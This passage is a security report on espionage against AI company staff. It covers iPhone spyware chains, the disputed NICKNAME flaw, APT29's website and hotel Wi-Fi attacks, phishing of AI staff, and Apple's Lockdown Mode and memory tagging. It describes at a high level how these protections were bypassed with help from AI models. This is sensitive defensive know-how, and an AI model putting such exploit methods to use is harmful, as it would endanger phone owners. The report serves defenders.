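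Apple warns people when it believes spyware has targeted them, but according to iVerify, owners of phones with confirmed Coruna or DarkSword infections received no warning. An employer that waits for Apple's warnings could miss these attacks.

Both kits mostly depend on old software, and Coruna stops running if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that WhatsApp said on 30 November 2026 it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update. The advertising operation's leaked code also listed attacks for newer versions, including iOS 26.3, but the files for some of them were missing, so the leak does not show that they worked.

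### What an AI company can take from the case

The victims worked for a company that studies spyware, and they had made no mistake that training could have prevented. An AI researcher could follow every rule about links and downloads and still have their phone infected.

Updates protect much better against Coruna than they did against Triangulation. An AI company can refuse work access to any phone with an old version of iOS, which would stop most of what criminals are now using. But the company could not have closed the four Triangulation flaws before Apple knew about them. The chain, in the form Kaspersky captured, did not work on versions after iOS 16.2, but phones already infected could not install those versions.

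Monitoring the office Wi-Fi exposed the campaign, but it would miss many infections elsewhere. In a log that Kaspersky published, the malicious process sent all its data over the mobile phone network. Checking backups can find infections that happened away from the office, but a backup of a private phone contains its owner's messages and photos, so employees may reasonably refuse to hand it over. Few AI companies are likely to have staff who could repeat the rest of the investigation, which took specialists more than six months.

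An employer can still limit what attackers learn from an infected phone by keeping work credentials off it and the phone out of sensitive conversations. Kaspersky's investigators assumed that the attackers were listening, so they met in person and put their phones in airplane mode, sometimes inside Faraday bags, which block radio signals. Blocking the signal does not by itself stop a recording, because the spyware saved sound to files and uploaded them separately. It is safer to leave the phone outside the room.

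## Suspected attacks on the phones of AI company staff, 2024 to 2026

No public investigation has captured an attack like Triangulation on the phone of someone who works for an AI company. The closest case is a disputed claim by the phone security firm iVerify (2025). That June, it reported unusual crashes on iPhones belonging to people at AI companies, political campaigns, media organisations and governments in the United States and the European Union. It suspected a zero-click attack through iMessage. Apple has fixed the flaw behind the crashes but denies that anyone used it to attack a phone.

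### The NICKNAME flaw

iPhone users can choose a name, photo and wallpaper for others to see in iMessage. When someone changes these, their phone sends an update to the people they message. iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name*, the technical report behind the announcement, traces what happens next. A program called imagent, which handles iMessage traffic, fetches the new details from Apple's iCloud service and passes them through BlastDoor, a walled-off program that inspects incoming content. It then stores the result in a data container and sends the contents to other parts of the system.

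The phone does this work on several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Before the fix, one thread could read the container while another was adding a newer update to it. With the wrong timing, the first thread could try to use memory that the phone had already released, which is called a use-after-free error. This normally crashes the program, but an attacker who controls what the phone puts in the released memory can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code. Apple fixed the error in iOS 18.3 by giving the reading thread its own copy of the data, which the other thread cannot change.

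iVerify named the flaw NICKNAME. An attacker would have to send many updates in quick succession, and would probably also need a way to find out where the phone keeps the relevant data in memory. Even then, NICKNAME would be only one link in a chain of exploits like the one used against Kaspersky. In principle the attacker needs no more than the target's phone number or Apple ID. In iVerify's own tests, though, an update arrived only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact. The firm reproduced the normal handling of an update on a Mac, but said that some of the tests that could strengthen its case were still outstanding.

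### The crashes, the empty folders and Apple's warning

Between April 2024 and January 2025, iVerify collected crash logs from nearly 50,000 devices. Crashes linked to nickname updates made up 0.0016% of the logs and occurred only on phones whose owners belonged to organisations that had reported earlier attacks. But imagent hardly ever crashed for any reason. Its crashes made up 0.0042% of the logs, so more than a third of them involved the nickname flaw.

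On one phone, the folders that hold message attachments began changing about 20 seconds after a crash, and investigators later found them empty. The Triangulation attackers had also left empty attachment folders. iVerify accepts that the owner might have deleted many messages at once, but points out that the changes happened well outside business hours.

The firm also describes a second round of deletion on the same phone, about 80 days later. In its conclusion, it treats both rounds as happening 20 seconds after a crash. The timeline doesn't support this for the second round, because it shows no imagent crash at that point, only a record of an urgent crash report to Apple on day 81, after some of the folders had already changed.

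The best evidence from outside the firm is a warning that Apple sent to a senior EU official about 30 days after one of these crashes on the official's phone. SC Media's *Apple warns users of mercenary spyware attacks on iPhones* (2026) explains that Apple sends such warnings when it has strong reason to believe that someone has targeted a user individually. Apple doesn't tell recipients which spyware it detected, so the warning may concern a different attack. It is also not evidence about anyone at an AI company.

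### Figures that do not match

The published accounts differ on several points. Some differences come from Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, which includes an interview with iVerify's chief operating officer, Rocky Cole, and others are within iVerify's own publications.

| Point | What the accounts give | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of log files with nickname crashes | iVerify's technical report: "less than 0.001%" in the text, 0.0016% in its data table. iVerify's announcement: 0.0001% in one place, below 0.001% in another | 0.0016%, the only figure that comes with a breakdown |
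| Phones with these crashes | Announcement: four of six suspect phones. Axios: three of six | Four, though nobody has explained the difference |
| Phones successfully hacked | Announcement: two with "clear signs". Technical report: moderate confidence in at least one | One or two suspected, none proved |
| AI companies involved | Announcement: "A.I. companies". Axios: one AI company. Technical report: technology companies only | At least one |
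| Latest suspected attack | Announcement: March 2025. Technical report: data up to January 2025 | Uncertain, since the published crash data stop in January |
| Version with the fix | Announcement: both iOS 18.3 and 18.3.1. Technical report and Apple: 18.3 | iOS 18.3 |

The disagreement over how many phones were hacked matters most. In its technical report, iVerify makes a weaker claim than "clear signs of successful exploitation". It has moderate confidence that the crashes came from attempted attacks, and writes that there is "no smoking gun" to prove it.

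Apple rejects even the weaker claim. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios that the company had analysed iVerify's information and considered the flaw a "conventional software bug". He said Apple's data from iPhones supported this, and that iVerify had not responded with meaningful technical evidence. Apple has data from far more phones than iVerify does, but outsiders cannot check it. Each company has a commercial interest in its own version, because reports of hidden attacks help iVerify sell its product and damage the iPhone's reputation for security.

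iVerify says independent experts vetted its findings, and names the Mac and iPhone security specialist Patrick Wardle. As the firm describes it, these experts were confident that people in the United States are having their phones hacked. This could be true even if nobody ever exploited NICKNAME.

### How much does the rarity prove?

A harmless bug of this type would also cause very few crashes, because two threads have to collide at exactly the wrong moment. The rarity of the crashes is therefore not evidence of an attack by itself. The argument for an attack depends on who owned the phones, and it is weaker if many of iVerify's customers are likely targets anyway.

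As a simplified example, suppose that four phones crashed and all four owners were likely targets. Assume that a harmless bug is equally likely to crash any customer's phone, that an attacker would choose only likely targets, and that an analyst put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before learning who the owners were. If a share *s* of all customers are likely targets, the chance that four harmless crashes would all hit such people is *s*⁴, so learning who the owners are multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/*s*⁴.

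| Likely targets among customers | Chance that four harmless crashes all hit them | Probability of an attack, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 1 in 16 | 14% |
| 80% | About 2 in 5 | 2.4% |

The starting figure of 1% is invented, and an analyst who started at even odds would reach 94% in the third row. But the strength of the evidence depends on how common likely targets are among the customers. The same four crashes range from close to proof when such targets are rare to almost no evidence when they are common.

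iVerify says it has no reason to think its sample leans heavily towards people at high risk, and that most of its users are rank-and-file. But its examples of ordinary users include employees of technology companies and government agencies, and it also cites links to technology companies and governments as signs that the owners of the crashed phones were likely targets. A stricter test, such as belonging to an organisation with credible evidence of earlier attacks, would cover fewer customers and make the coincidence harder to dismiss. iVerify could largely settle the matter by reporting what share of all its customers pass that test. It should apply the test without knowing whose phones crashed, because it is easy to find reasons why someone might be a target once their phone looks suspicious.

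The example also assumes that harmless crashes happen at random. Campaign staff and journalists may exchange more messages than most people, which would give a harmless bug more chances to crash their phones. But the calculation also leaves out the empty folders and Apple's warning, both of which make it more likely that an attack occurred.

The suggestion that China was responsible also calls for caution. iVerify reports that every victim had previously been a target of the Chinese Communist Party, had business interests that mattered to the party, or had campaigned against it. Almost anyone at a leading American AI company would meet the second condition. iVerify says it lacks the evidence for a clear attribution.

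The flaw was probably real, and someone may have exploited it. The evidence that anyone targeted AI staff in particular is weaker. iVerify did not identify the owner of the phone with the empty folders, and the known recipient of Apple's warning worked in government.

### APT29's attacks on outdated phones

The evidence is much firmer for a campaign that the French security company Sekoia discovered in October 2026, although the campaign's known targets do not include AI staff. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source*, published on 4 November, describes attacks on iPhones and Android phones through websites that the targets might visit. IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026) reports that Sekoia attributes the attacks, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

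To reach phones, the attackers added malicious code to real websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer, a US chemical industry association, a far-right European party and a Bulgarian military-related organisation. They also built copies of two well-known sites. One belonged to America250, which commemorates 250 years of US independence, and the other to Raffles London at The OWO, a luxury hotel near the Ministry of Defence and Downing Street. The researchers thought the copy of the hotel's site might have been meant for diplomats and other prominent guests, according to *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026).

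The third method reached the most people. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that between 27 August and 3 September the attackers altered a script belonging to Plerdy, a Ukrainian company that measures website traffic. Visitors to hundreds of sites, including some connected with Ukraine's army, special forces and drone makers, may have loaded the altered script.

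Whichever way it arrived, the code first checked the visitor's phone and browser, then sent a suitable exploit if it had one. Some coverage calls the attacks zero-click, but the victim did have to open a web page. What the attackers could take depended on the software:

| Software on the phone | What the attackers could take |
|---|---|
| iOS 16.7 | Cookies from the browser and apps |
| iOS 18.5 | Messages, including WhatsApp and Telegram databases; saved passwords; contacts; photos; notes; files in iCloud Drive; records of emails |
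| Android, with Chrome versions 139 to 145 except 143 | Browser data, cookies and Wi-Fi passwords |

The iOS 18.5 exploits came from DarkSword, a kit that criminals have also used. Even the attacks that stole only cookies could matter to an employer, because a phone's cookies may include session tokens for work accounts.

All the exploits used vulnerabilities that had already been patched (N-days), so the attacks would have failed on a fully updated phone. APT29 appears to have relied on such exploits before. Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes how Google found N-day exploits on Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024 and linked them to APT29 with moderate confidence. A state that can afford zero-days may still save them for people it can't reach by cheaper means, so late updates expose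 employees on whom it wouldn't use a zero-day.

An update can prevent the theft only if the employee installs it before visiting one of these sites. Antoniuk reports that the attackers took what they wanted without trying to stay on the phone, so a later inspection might find nothing. An employee who visited one of the sites with an outdated phone would be safer replacing the saved passwords and ending every open session as well as updating the phone.

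Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers hacked. It also could not tell whether they targeted particular people or took data from any vulnerable phone and looked for valuable victims afterwards. The second method could affect an AI researcher who had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine. But none of the sites named in the coverage belongs to an AI company, and most suggest the attackers were interested in the war, governments or industry.

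### Phishing AI staff, and phishing in their names

The clearest evidence that spies target AI staff is an email attack. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a group probably based in China emailed malware to some OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses in May 2024. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file supposedly about the problem. Anyone who opened it would have seen a list of error messages while Windows malware installed itself in the background. The malware could run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

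Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) had reported in May the security firm Proofpoint's finding that fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation had received such emails. OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its image of the message, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign. OpenAI says the attempts failed and that its defences stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. It gives less detail about personal accounts, which an employer's email filter does not protect. The malware was written for Windows computers, so this case is not evidence of an attack on phones.

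In February 2026, a China-aligned spy group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an analyst at an American think tank, according to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which calls the group TA419. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the subject line asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

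Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, explains that the first messages contained nothing malicious and invited the recipient to join a fake advisory committee or help with a Senate report. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a false login page for Microsoft's OneDrive storage service. The page passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft in real time, so the password and the one-time code both worked. The attackers then kept the session cookie, and their page ticked the "Keep me signed in" box to make the stolen session last longer.

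Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that replace passwords. A passkey works only with the website that registered it, so a browser will not use it on a fake page, even if the page deceives the user. Proofpoint also advises people to check unexpected approaches through a separate channel. An analyst who received the February email could have contacted the Anthropic employee at a known number or address.

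TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint believes it wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than to steal technology. The firm linked the group to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026) reports that analysts had found no confirmed break-in. The hackers used the Anthropic employee's identity to make the emails credible, but the employee was not their target. Even so, a policy expert's mailbox may well contain correspondence with AI company staff, and a thief could use it to write to them from an address they trust.

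### What the public evidence supports

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence. The hiring suggests that the companies take the threat from foreign intelligence services seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone has hacked their employees' phones.

Apple's warnings also do not show whether AI researchers have been targeted. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes a round of warnings that began around the end of October 2026. Apple does not publish the recipients' names, and the first two to come forward were a journalist in Turkey and a Lebanese filmmaker. AI researchers could be among the others without the public knowing.

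The table ranks the main claims from the best supported to the least.

| Status | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Hackers have sent malware to AI company staff. | OpenAI confirmed the emails of May 2024. The malware was for Windows, and OpenAI says the attempts failed. |
| Shown | Hackers have impersonated AI company staff to deceive others. | Proofpoint documented the use of an Anthropic employee's identity in February 2026. |
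| Suspected, with good evidence | Groups working for China were behind both email campaigns. | Security researchers point to malware, servers and choice of targets. China denies hacking. |
| Suspected, and disputed | Someone tried a zero-click attack on the iPhone of a person at an AI company. | iVerify has moderate confidence in the attempted attacks as a whole. Apple rejects the claim. |
| Unknown | Spyware has taken over an AI employee's phone. | No public case confirms it. iVerify suspects one or two successful hacks but has not tied either to AI staff. |
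| Unknown | APT29's website attacks reached AI staff. | Sekoia did not establish who the victims were. |
| Unknown | An intruder has used an employee's phone to reach an AI company's code or model weights. | No public evidence either way. |

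## Hardened phones: Lockdown Mode and memory tagging

Training can't protect an employee from a message that infects a phone without a tap, so the phone has to resist the attack. Apple offers two main protections. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022, switches off features that attackers can exploit. Memory tagging, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, makes many software flaws harder to exploit. In 2026, researchers working with AI models got past both, but a protected phone is still much harder to break into for attackers without such skills.

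### What Lockdown Mode switches off

An iPhone normally opens attachments, fetches link previews and runs complicated web code without asking its owner, so a stranger can send data straight to software that may contain a flaw. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* lists most of the features that Lockdown Mode restricts. Access Now's *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode* and a guide by EFF, another digital rights group, add several more.

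| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Message attachments | Blocks most types other than images | A way to get a malicious file opened automatically, which was the first step of the Triangulation attack |
| Link previews | Turns them off | A way to make the phone load material from a web address before the owner taps on it |
| Web pages | Turns off just-in-time compilation (which speeds up a page's JavaScript), WebAssembly (another format for fast web code) and web fonts | Complex parts of the browser in which attackers look for flaws |
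| FaceTime calls and invitations | Blocks them if the user has not contacted the sender before | Automatic processing of a stranger's call or invitation |
| Wired connections | Blocks computers and accessories while the phone is locked | A data connection to a phone that someone has seized or borrowed |
| Configuration profiles | Prevents anyone from installing these files of settings | A way to trick the owner into sending traffic through the attacker's server |

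Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, gives a stricter FaceTime rule that lets a call through only if the user has called the caller within the past 30 days.

Lockdown Mode leaves some routes of attack open. Images still arrive, so an attacker could use a flaw in the software that displays them. Apps from other companies also process messages and calls in their own code, so blocking FaceTime calls doesn't block calls in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In September 2026 the security firm Calif described a zero-click worm that spread through WeChat calls on both iPhones and Android phones. Users can also exempt websites they trust from the web restrictions, which would help an attacker who hijacks one of those sites. APT29 hijacked real websites in 2026.

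Android has a similar setting, Advanced Protection, which Google added in Android 16 in 2025. It blocks apps from unknown sources, turns off some of the browser's faster ways of running JavaScript, and restarts a phone that has been locked for three days. After a restart, most of the phone's data remains encrypted until the owner enters the passcode.

GrapheneOS replaces the phone's operating system with a hardened version of Android, mainly for Google's Pixel phones. It refuses new USB data connections while the phone is locked, restarts a locked phone after 18 hours by default, and applies memory tagging to the system and many apps. Pixel phones also have an option called "Lockdown", but according to EFF it only turns off fingerprint and face unlocking.

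### Lockdown Mode against real spyware

Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* also quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab and has seen no evidence of such an attack. The article's title goes further than either statement, since neither Apple nor Ó Cearbhaill would know about a successful infection that nobody found.

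Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented cases in which Lockdown Mode blocked the commercial spyware products Pegasus and Predator, according to *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked* by the news aggregator Particle.news.

Lockdown Mode can also expose an attack. In a case Citizen Lab published in April 2023, a Pegasus exploit went through the iPhone's smart-home software. For a short time, targets using Lockdown Mode saw a warning on their screens when someone tried the exploit on them. The warnings later stopped, perhaps because NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, had found a way to avoid triggering them. Citizen Lab still saw no case in which the exploit worked against a phone in Lockdown Mode.

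Particle.news reports that Google's researchers found spyware that stops if it detects Lockdown Mode, and the Coruna kit behaves the same way. Stopping protects the user, but it doesn't prove that the attack would have failed. People who turn on the mode are more likely to have their phones examined, so an attacker may give up rather than risk losing an expensive exploit.

### How memory tagging works

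Programs store data in blocks of memory and find each block through a pointer, which holds its address. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of one block into the next. In a use-after-free error, such as NICKNAME, it uses a pointer to a block the phone has already released. 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* cites Google and Microsoft figures attributing about 70% of the severe flaws in their code to memory errors.

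With tagging, the phone gives each block of memory a secret number, called a tag, and stores the same number in pointers to that block. Whenever a program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the phone stops the program and logs the crash. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, and the phone changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so most overflows and outdated pointers cause a mismatch.

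Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the company's version of memory tagging. The processor checks the tag immediately, whereas some other designs can report a mismatch after a delay, which gives the attacker time to act. Apple also groups data in memory by purpose, which protects larger blocks without using tags. The system requires an A19 or M5 chip or later and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Developers of messaging apps can use the same protection but have to turn it on themselves.

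A 4-bit tag has 16 possible values, so an attacker who guesses one blindly succeeds 1 time in 16. If the attack needs two independent guesses, both succeed 1 time in 256. An attacker who can start again after each crash will succeed after 15 crashes on average with one unknown tag, or 255 with two. Each kernel crash restarts the whole phone, which the owner would probably notice.

These odds apply only if the attacker has to guess.

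| Situation | Chance of passing the tag check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown tag | 1 in 16 | The attacker guesses blindly. |
| Two unknown tags | 1 in 256 | The guesses are independent. |
| Overflow into the neighbouring block | None | Neighbouring blocks always have different tags. |
| Overflow inside a single block | Certain | The whole block has the same tag. |
| The attacker has learned the tag | Certain | No guess is necessary. |
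| A flaw that does not involve memory errors | Not applicable | The program uses its memory correctly, so the tags match. |

Researchers have shown that attackers can learn memory tags. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it, and this can leave small timing differences that reveal a tag. Apple cites two studies that used these differences to bypass tagging on Google's Pixel phones, and says it designed its own chips to prevent this. It also argues that Google has not integrated tagging deeply enough into Android. Apple competes with Google, and its criticism concerns Google's version of Android rather than GrapheneOS.

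Apple's own attack team tried to break the company's system between 2020 and 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real attackers had used, replacing blocked steps with newer flaws, but could not get any of them to work. Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, provides some outside support for this result. It acknowledges in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction tool works on older chips but fails on the A19 and M5. The company has no commercial reason to exaggerate that failure, although extracting data from a phone in hand is a different task from infecting one remotely.

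### The bypasses of 2026

In 2026 Calif got past Apple's protections three times, with help from AI models each time.

| Date | Target | What the attacker needs first | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A Mac with an M5 chip and memory tagging | A program already running on the Mac as an ordinary user | Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6. |
| October | An iPhone 18 Pro with iOS 27.0.1 | Not published | According to Calif, iOS 27.2 closed most of the flaws. |
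| November | An iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, with a version before iOS 27.2 | The owner's agreement to receive a PDF over AirDrop | On 12 November, the flaw that let the attack survive an update was still open. |

Using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Calif found the flaws on 25 April and had a working Mac exploit by 1 May. The model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but getting past memory tagging also took human expertise. The exploit gives full control only to someone who can already run a program on the Mac, so an attacker would first need to get one running there, for example through a fake software project like the one the developer at Safe downloaded.

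Calif gave its second demonstration at the Hexacon conference in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the attack survived a full restart of the phone, which nobody had shown on current Apple hardware since iOS 9, about a decade earlier. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* confirms that the attack bypassed memory tagging. There was no sign that anyone was using these flaws against real targets.

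On 3 November, Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. The owner accepts a PDF over AirDrop, and soon afterwards an animation made by Calif takes over the screen. The animation reappears after an update to iOS 27.2, even before the owner enters the passcode. MacTechNews' *Apples Lockdown-Modus geknackt* explains that AirDrop displayed the file as soon as it arrived, whereas Messages and Safari do not immediately show previews in Lockdown Mode. It is unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2.

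*Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) summarises further details from Stefan Esser, a member of the team. The iPhone opens such PDFs in its Preview app, where memory tagging is active only if Lockdown Mode is on. Lockdown Mode had therefore added a protection, but Calif still got past it. Esser called Apple's statements about Lockdown Mode mainly marketing, and said the mode can at best turn off functions, tighten protections or make a zero-click attack require a click.

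Employers still benefit from forcing an attacker to get the target to click. By default, an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from the owner's contacts. The owner can allow strangers for ten minutes at a time, but the sender must also enter a six-digit code from the owner. An attacker would have to be nearby and persuade the target to cooperate. A company could also turn off AirDrop on its phones.

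AI may reduce the value of these defences over time. Rechsteiner reports that, according to a talk by the team, Calif had access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work and could use it to create, within hours, attacks that need at most one click. Apple's protections were meant to make exploits slow and expensive to develop. But the same tools also help find flaws before attackers use them. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published in July, mentions 38 vulnerabilities that the firm had reported to Apple since March.

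### Pegasus in Serbia and the search for infections

Governments still use commercial spyware against people whose work matters to them. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026), published on 19 October, concludes with high confidence that Vladan Đokić's phone was hacked with Pegasus that year. Đokić is the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) quotes Citizen Lab's finding that the attack was zero-click. His was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia in 2026. An earlier investigation had identified 14 people, including protesters and opposition politicians, who were targeted with Pegasus or other spyware.

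The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, examined Đokić's phone, and Citizen Lab confirmed the result. Apple had warned Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had worked on a corruption case involving government officials, that spyware had targeted him, but neither group could identify the spyware from his phone.

Crash logs can record a failed attack, and memory tagging should make them more useful to investigators. If an attacker guesses a memory tag wrong, the program stops before the attacker controls it, so the attacker may have no chance to delete the log. But ordinary programming errors also cause tag mismatches, so a suspicious crash is worth investigating but doesn't prove there was an attack.

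An owner can also create a diagnostic file containing logs and details of running programs and send it to a specialist. In January 2024 Kaspersky showed that some spyware leaves traces in one of these logs, which records programs that delay a shutdown. Frequent restarts gave investigators more entries to examine. But in October 2025 iVerify reported that iOS 26 overwrites the log at each restart, so anyone who suspects an infection should save a diagnostic file before restarting.

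Restarting can also remove spyware such as the Triangulation implant, but Calif's October demonstration showed that some attacks survive it.

Criminals could imitate Apple's warnings about spyware. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* advises recipients to sign in directly to Apple's account website, which displays any real warning at the top of the page. A real email from Apple will not ask for a password or tell the recipient to install anything. Access Now advises people at risk not to erase the phone, because that can destroy evidence. An AI company should therefore give the employee a replacement and keep the suspect phone for examination.

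A clean scan is only weak evidence that a phone is uninfected. Scanning software mostly looks for traces of known spyware, attackers delete evidence, and investigators often have only a backup of the phone rather than its full contents. Suppose a phone has a 2% chance of being infected, and a scan detects half of all infections with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance of infection only to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate for undiscovered spyware.

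In September 2026 Calif found Endpoint Security, the interface that EDR products use to monitor programs on Macs, in a test version of iOS 27.2. If Apple lets employers' security software use it on iPhones, companies could watch for attacks continuously instead of relying on occasional scans.

### Whether to issue a separate work phone

Memory tagging requires a recent phone but otherwise has almost no downside for the user. Lockdown Mode is more disruptive. Some websites load incorrectly or look strange, colleagues can't send documents through Messages, and shared photo albums disappear. People who want those features on their private phones may turn the mode off or never turn it on.

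A separate work phone largely avoids this conflict. Employees are more likely to accept Lockdown Mode on a phone they use only for work. The employer can leave off WeChat and other apps that strangers could use to reach the employee, and keep the number private. It can also check the phone's backups for spyware without reading the employee's family messages.

Access Now notes that a phone in Lockdown Mode can't join an employer's device management system, so the company has to enrol it before turning the mode on. The company should also avoid handing out old phones. *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a hardware flaw in iPhones with A12 and A13 chips that lets an attacker with a USB connection take control while the phone starts up. No software update can fix it.

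A separate, restricted work phone only helps if employees keep work off their private phones. An employee who can't open a document on the restricted phone may ask a colleague to send it to the private one, where the employer has no protection. Staff need a convenient alternative, such as opening documents on a managed laptop. Both phones still have to stay out of sensitive meetings.

A separate phone in Lockdown Mode is most justified for people who can approve access to model weights or who know the most valuable research, because a state has the most reason to use an expensive exploit on them. For other staff, a recent phone with memory tagging and prompt updates gives much of the protection, and they will be far less tempted to work around it.

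## Hotel and provider networks: DarkHotel and Secret Blizzard

Hardening an employee's phone does not protect the laptop they connect to a hotel's Wi-Fi. Whoever controls a network can choose the page guests see when they first go online, and spies have used that page since at least 2010 to get malware onto business travellers' computers. In Moscow, a group from Russia's FSB has attacked foreign embassies in a similar way from inside internet providers, so switching to another Wi-Fi network does not avoid the attack.

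### DarkHotel: malware prepared for one guest

Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* (2014) describes a group that broke into the networks of luxury hotels in Asia and waited for particular guests. The hotels asked guests to log in with their surname and room number. When a chosen guest connected, over Wi-Fi or the cable in the room, the attackers' altered login page offered an update to a program such as Adobe Flash or Google Toolbar. The download contained the real installer and a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access. The attackers used the backdoor to find out whose computer they had reached, then sent the more valuable victims' computers a program that recorded typing and another that collected saved passwords.

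The attackers knew the guest's full name, room number and expected times of arrival and departure. *DarkHotel* (Zetter, 2014) describes one case in which they put the malware on the hotel's server days before the guest arrived and deleted it days after he left. Only a few guests received the false updates. Kaspersky sent researchers to the same hotels with test computers, but nobody attacked them. The company suspected that the attackers were misusing check-in records, but it never established how they chose their victims.

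The hotel attacks peaked between August 2010 and the end of 2013, although some of the group's tools date from 2007. The targets included chief executives, sales directors and senior research staff. They worked in fields including electronics, private equity, pharmaceuticals, chemicals, cosmetics, car making and defence. Many were Americans or Asians doing business in the Asia-Pacific region.

Kaspersky also counted thousands of infections, about 90% of them in Japan, Taiwan, China, Russia and South Korea. Those figures are a poor measure of the hotel attacks, because DarkHotel also spread malware through file-sharing sites, where people downloaded one infected archive more than 30,000 times in under six months.

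There is little evidence about who was responsible. The malware contains Korean words, and its password collector shuts down on a Windows computer set to Korean. This suggests that whoever wrote it spoke Korean, but not which government they worked for, if any. Schneier (2014), in *Sophisticated Targeted Attack Via Hotel Networks*, thought a state was fairly obviously behind it but that nobody could tell which one. Later researchers, including Fokker and Seret (2022) in *Suspected DarkHotel APT activity update*, have called the group "suspected South Korean".

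Fokker and Seret describe a possible return of DarkHotel. In December 2021, someone posing as Macao's tourism office emailed malware to 17 hotels there. Another message asked staff to open a spreadsheet and say whether the people listed in it were guests, which could be one way to find out who is staying where. At least one of the hotels was due to host international conferences. The researchers have only moderate confidence that DarkHotel was responsible, partly because other criminals were using the same server.

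### Later attacks through hotels

In July 2017 the security firm FireEye found attacks on hotels in seven European countries and one in the Middle East. It attributed them with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that several governments link to Russian military intelligence. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Target Hotels in Europe* explains that the attackers emailed hotel staff a fake reservation form, then moved through the hotels' networks with EternalBlue, a leaked exploit linked to the US National Security Agency. FireEye saw no theft of guests' passwords that month. But Fortune's *Hackers With Ties to Russia Target Hotels Across Europe* (2017) reports that in autumn 2016 the group broke into a US government employee's computer at a European hotel. The employee fell for a fake Flash update, and 12 hours later the attackers, probably on the same guest Wi-Fi, logged in to the employee's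 email. The employee later reconnected the computer to the agency's network in the United States, and the infection spread there.

A much wider campaign, which Microsoft (2026) calls CaptiveCrunch, began in May 2026. Microsoft attributes it to part of Midnight Blizzard, its name for APT29, which also attacked outdated phones through websites. The attackers took control of networks with captive portals, the login pages that hotels, airports and conference centres show to new users. The affected venues used similar equipment and management systems, so the attackers may have got in through a shared supplier. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues found compromised equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Employees of financial, legal, health care and energy companies, among others, had connected through it.

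The attackers tampered with DNS, the system that translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server, so a guest who tried to visit a real Microsoft site could be sent to the attackers' server instead. Some guests saw a fake update, or instructions to paste a command into Windows to repair an error. The resulting malware could record through the microphone and camera, copy session tokens, and search for files by type, with separate categories for code and cryptographic keys. An AI engineer's laptop may well hold session tokens, code and keys.

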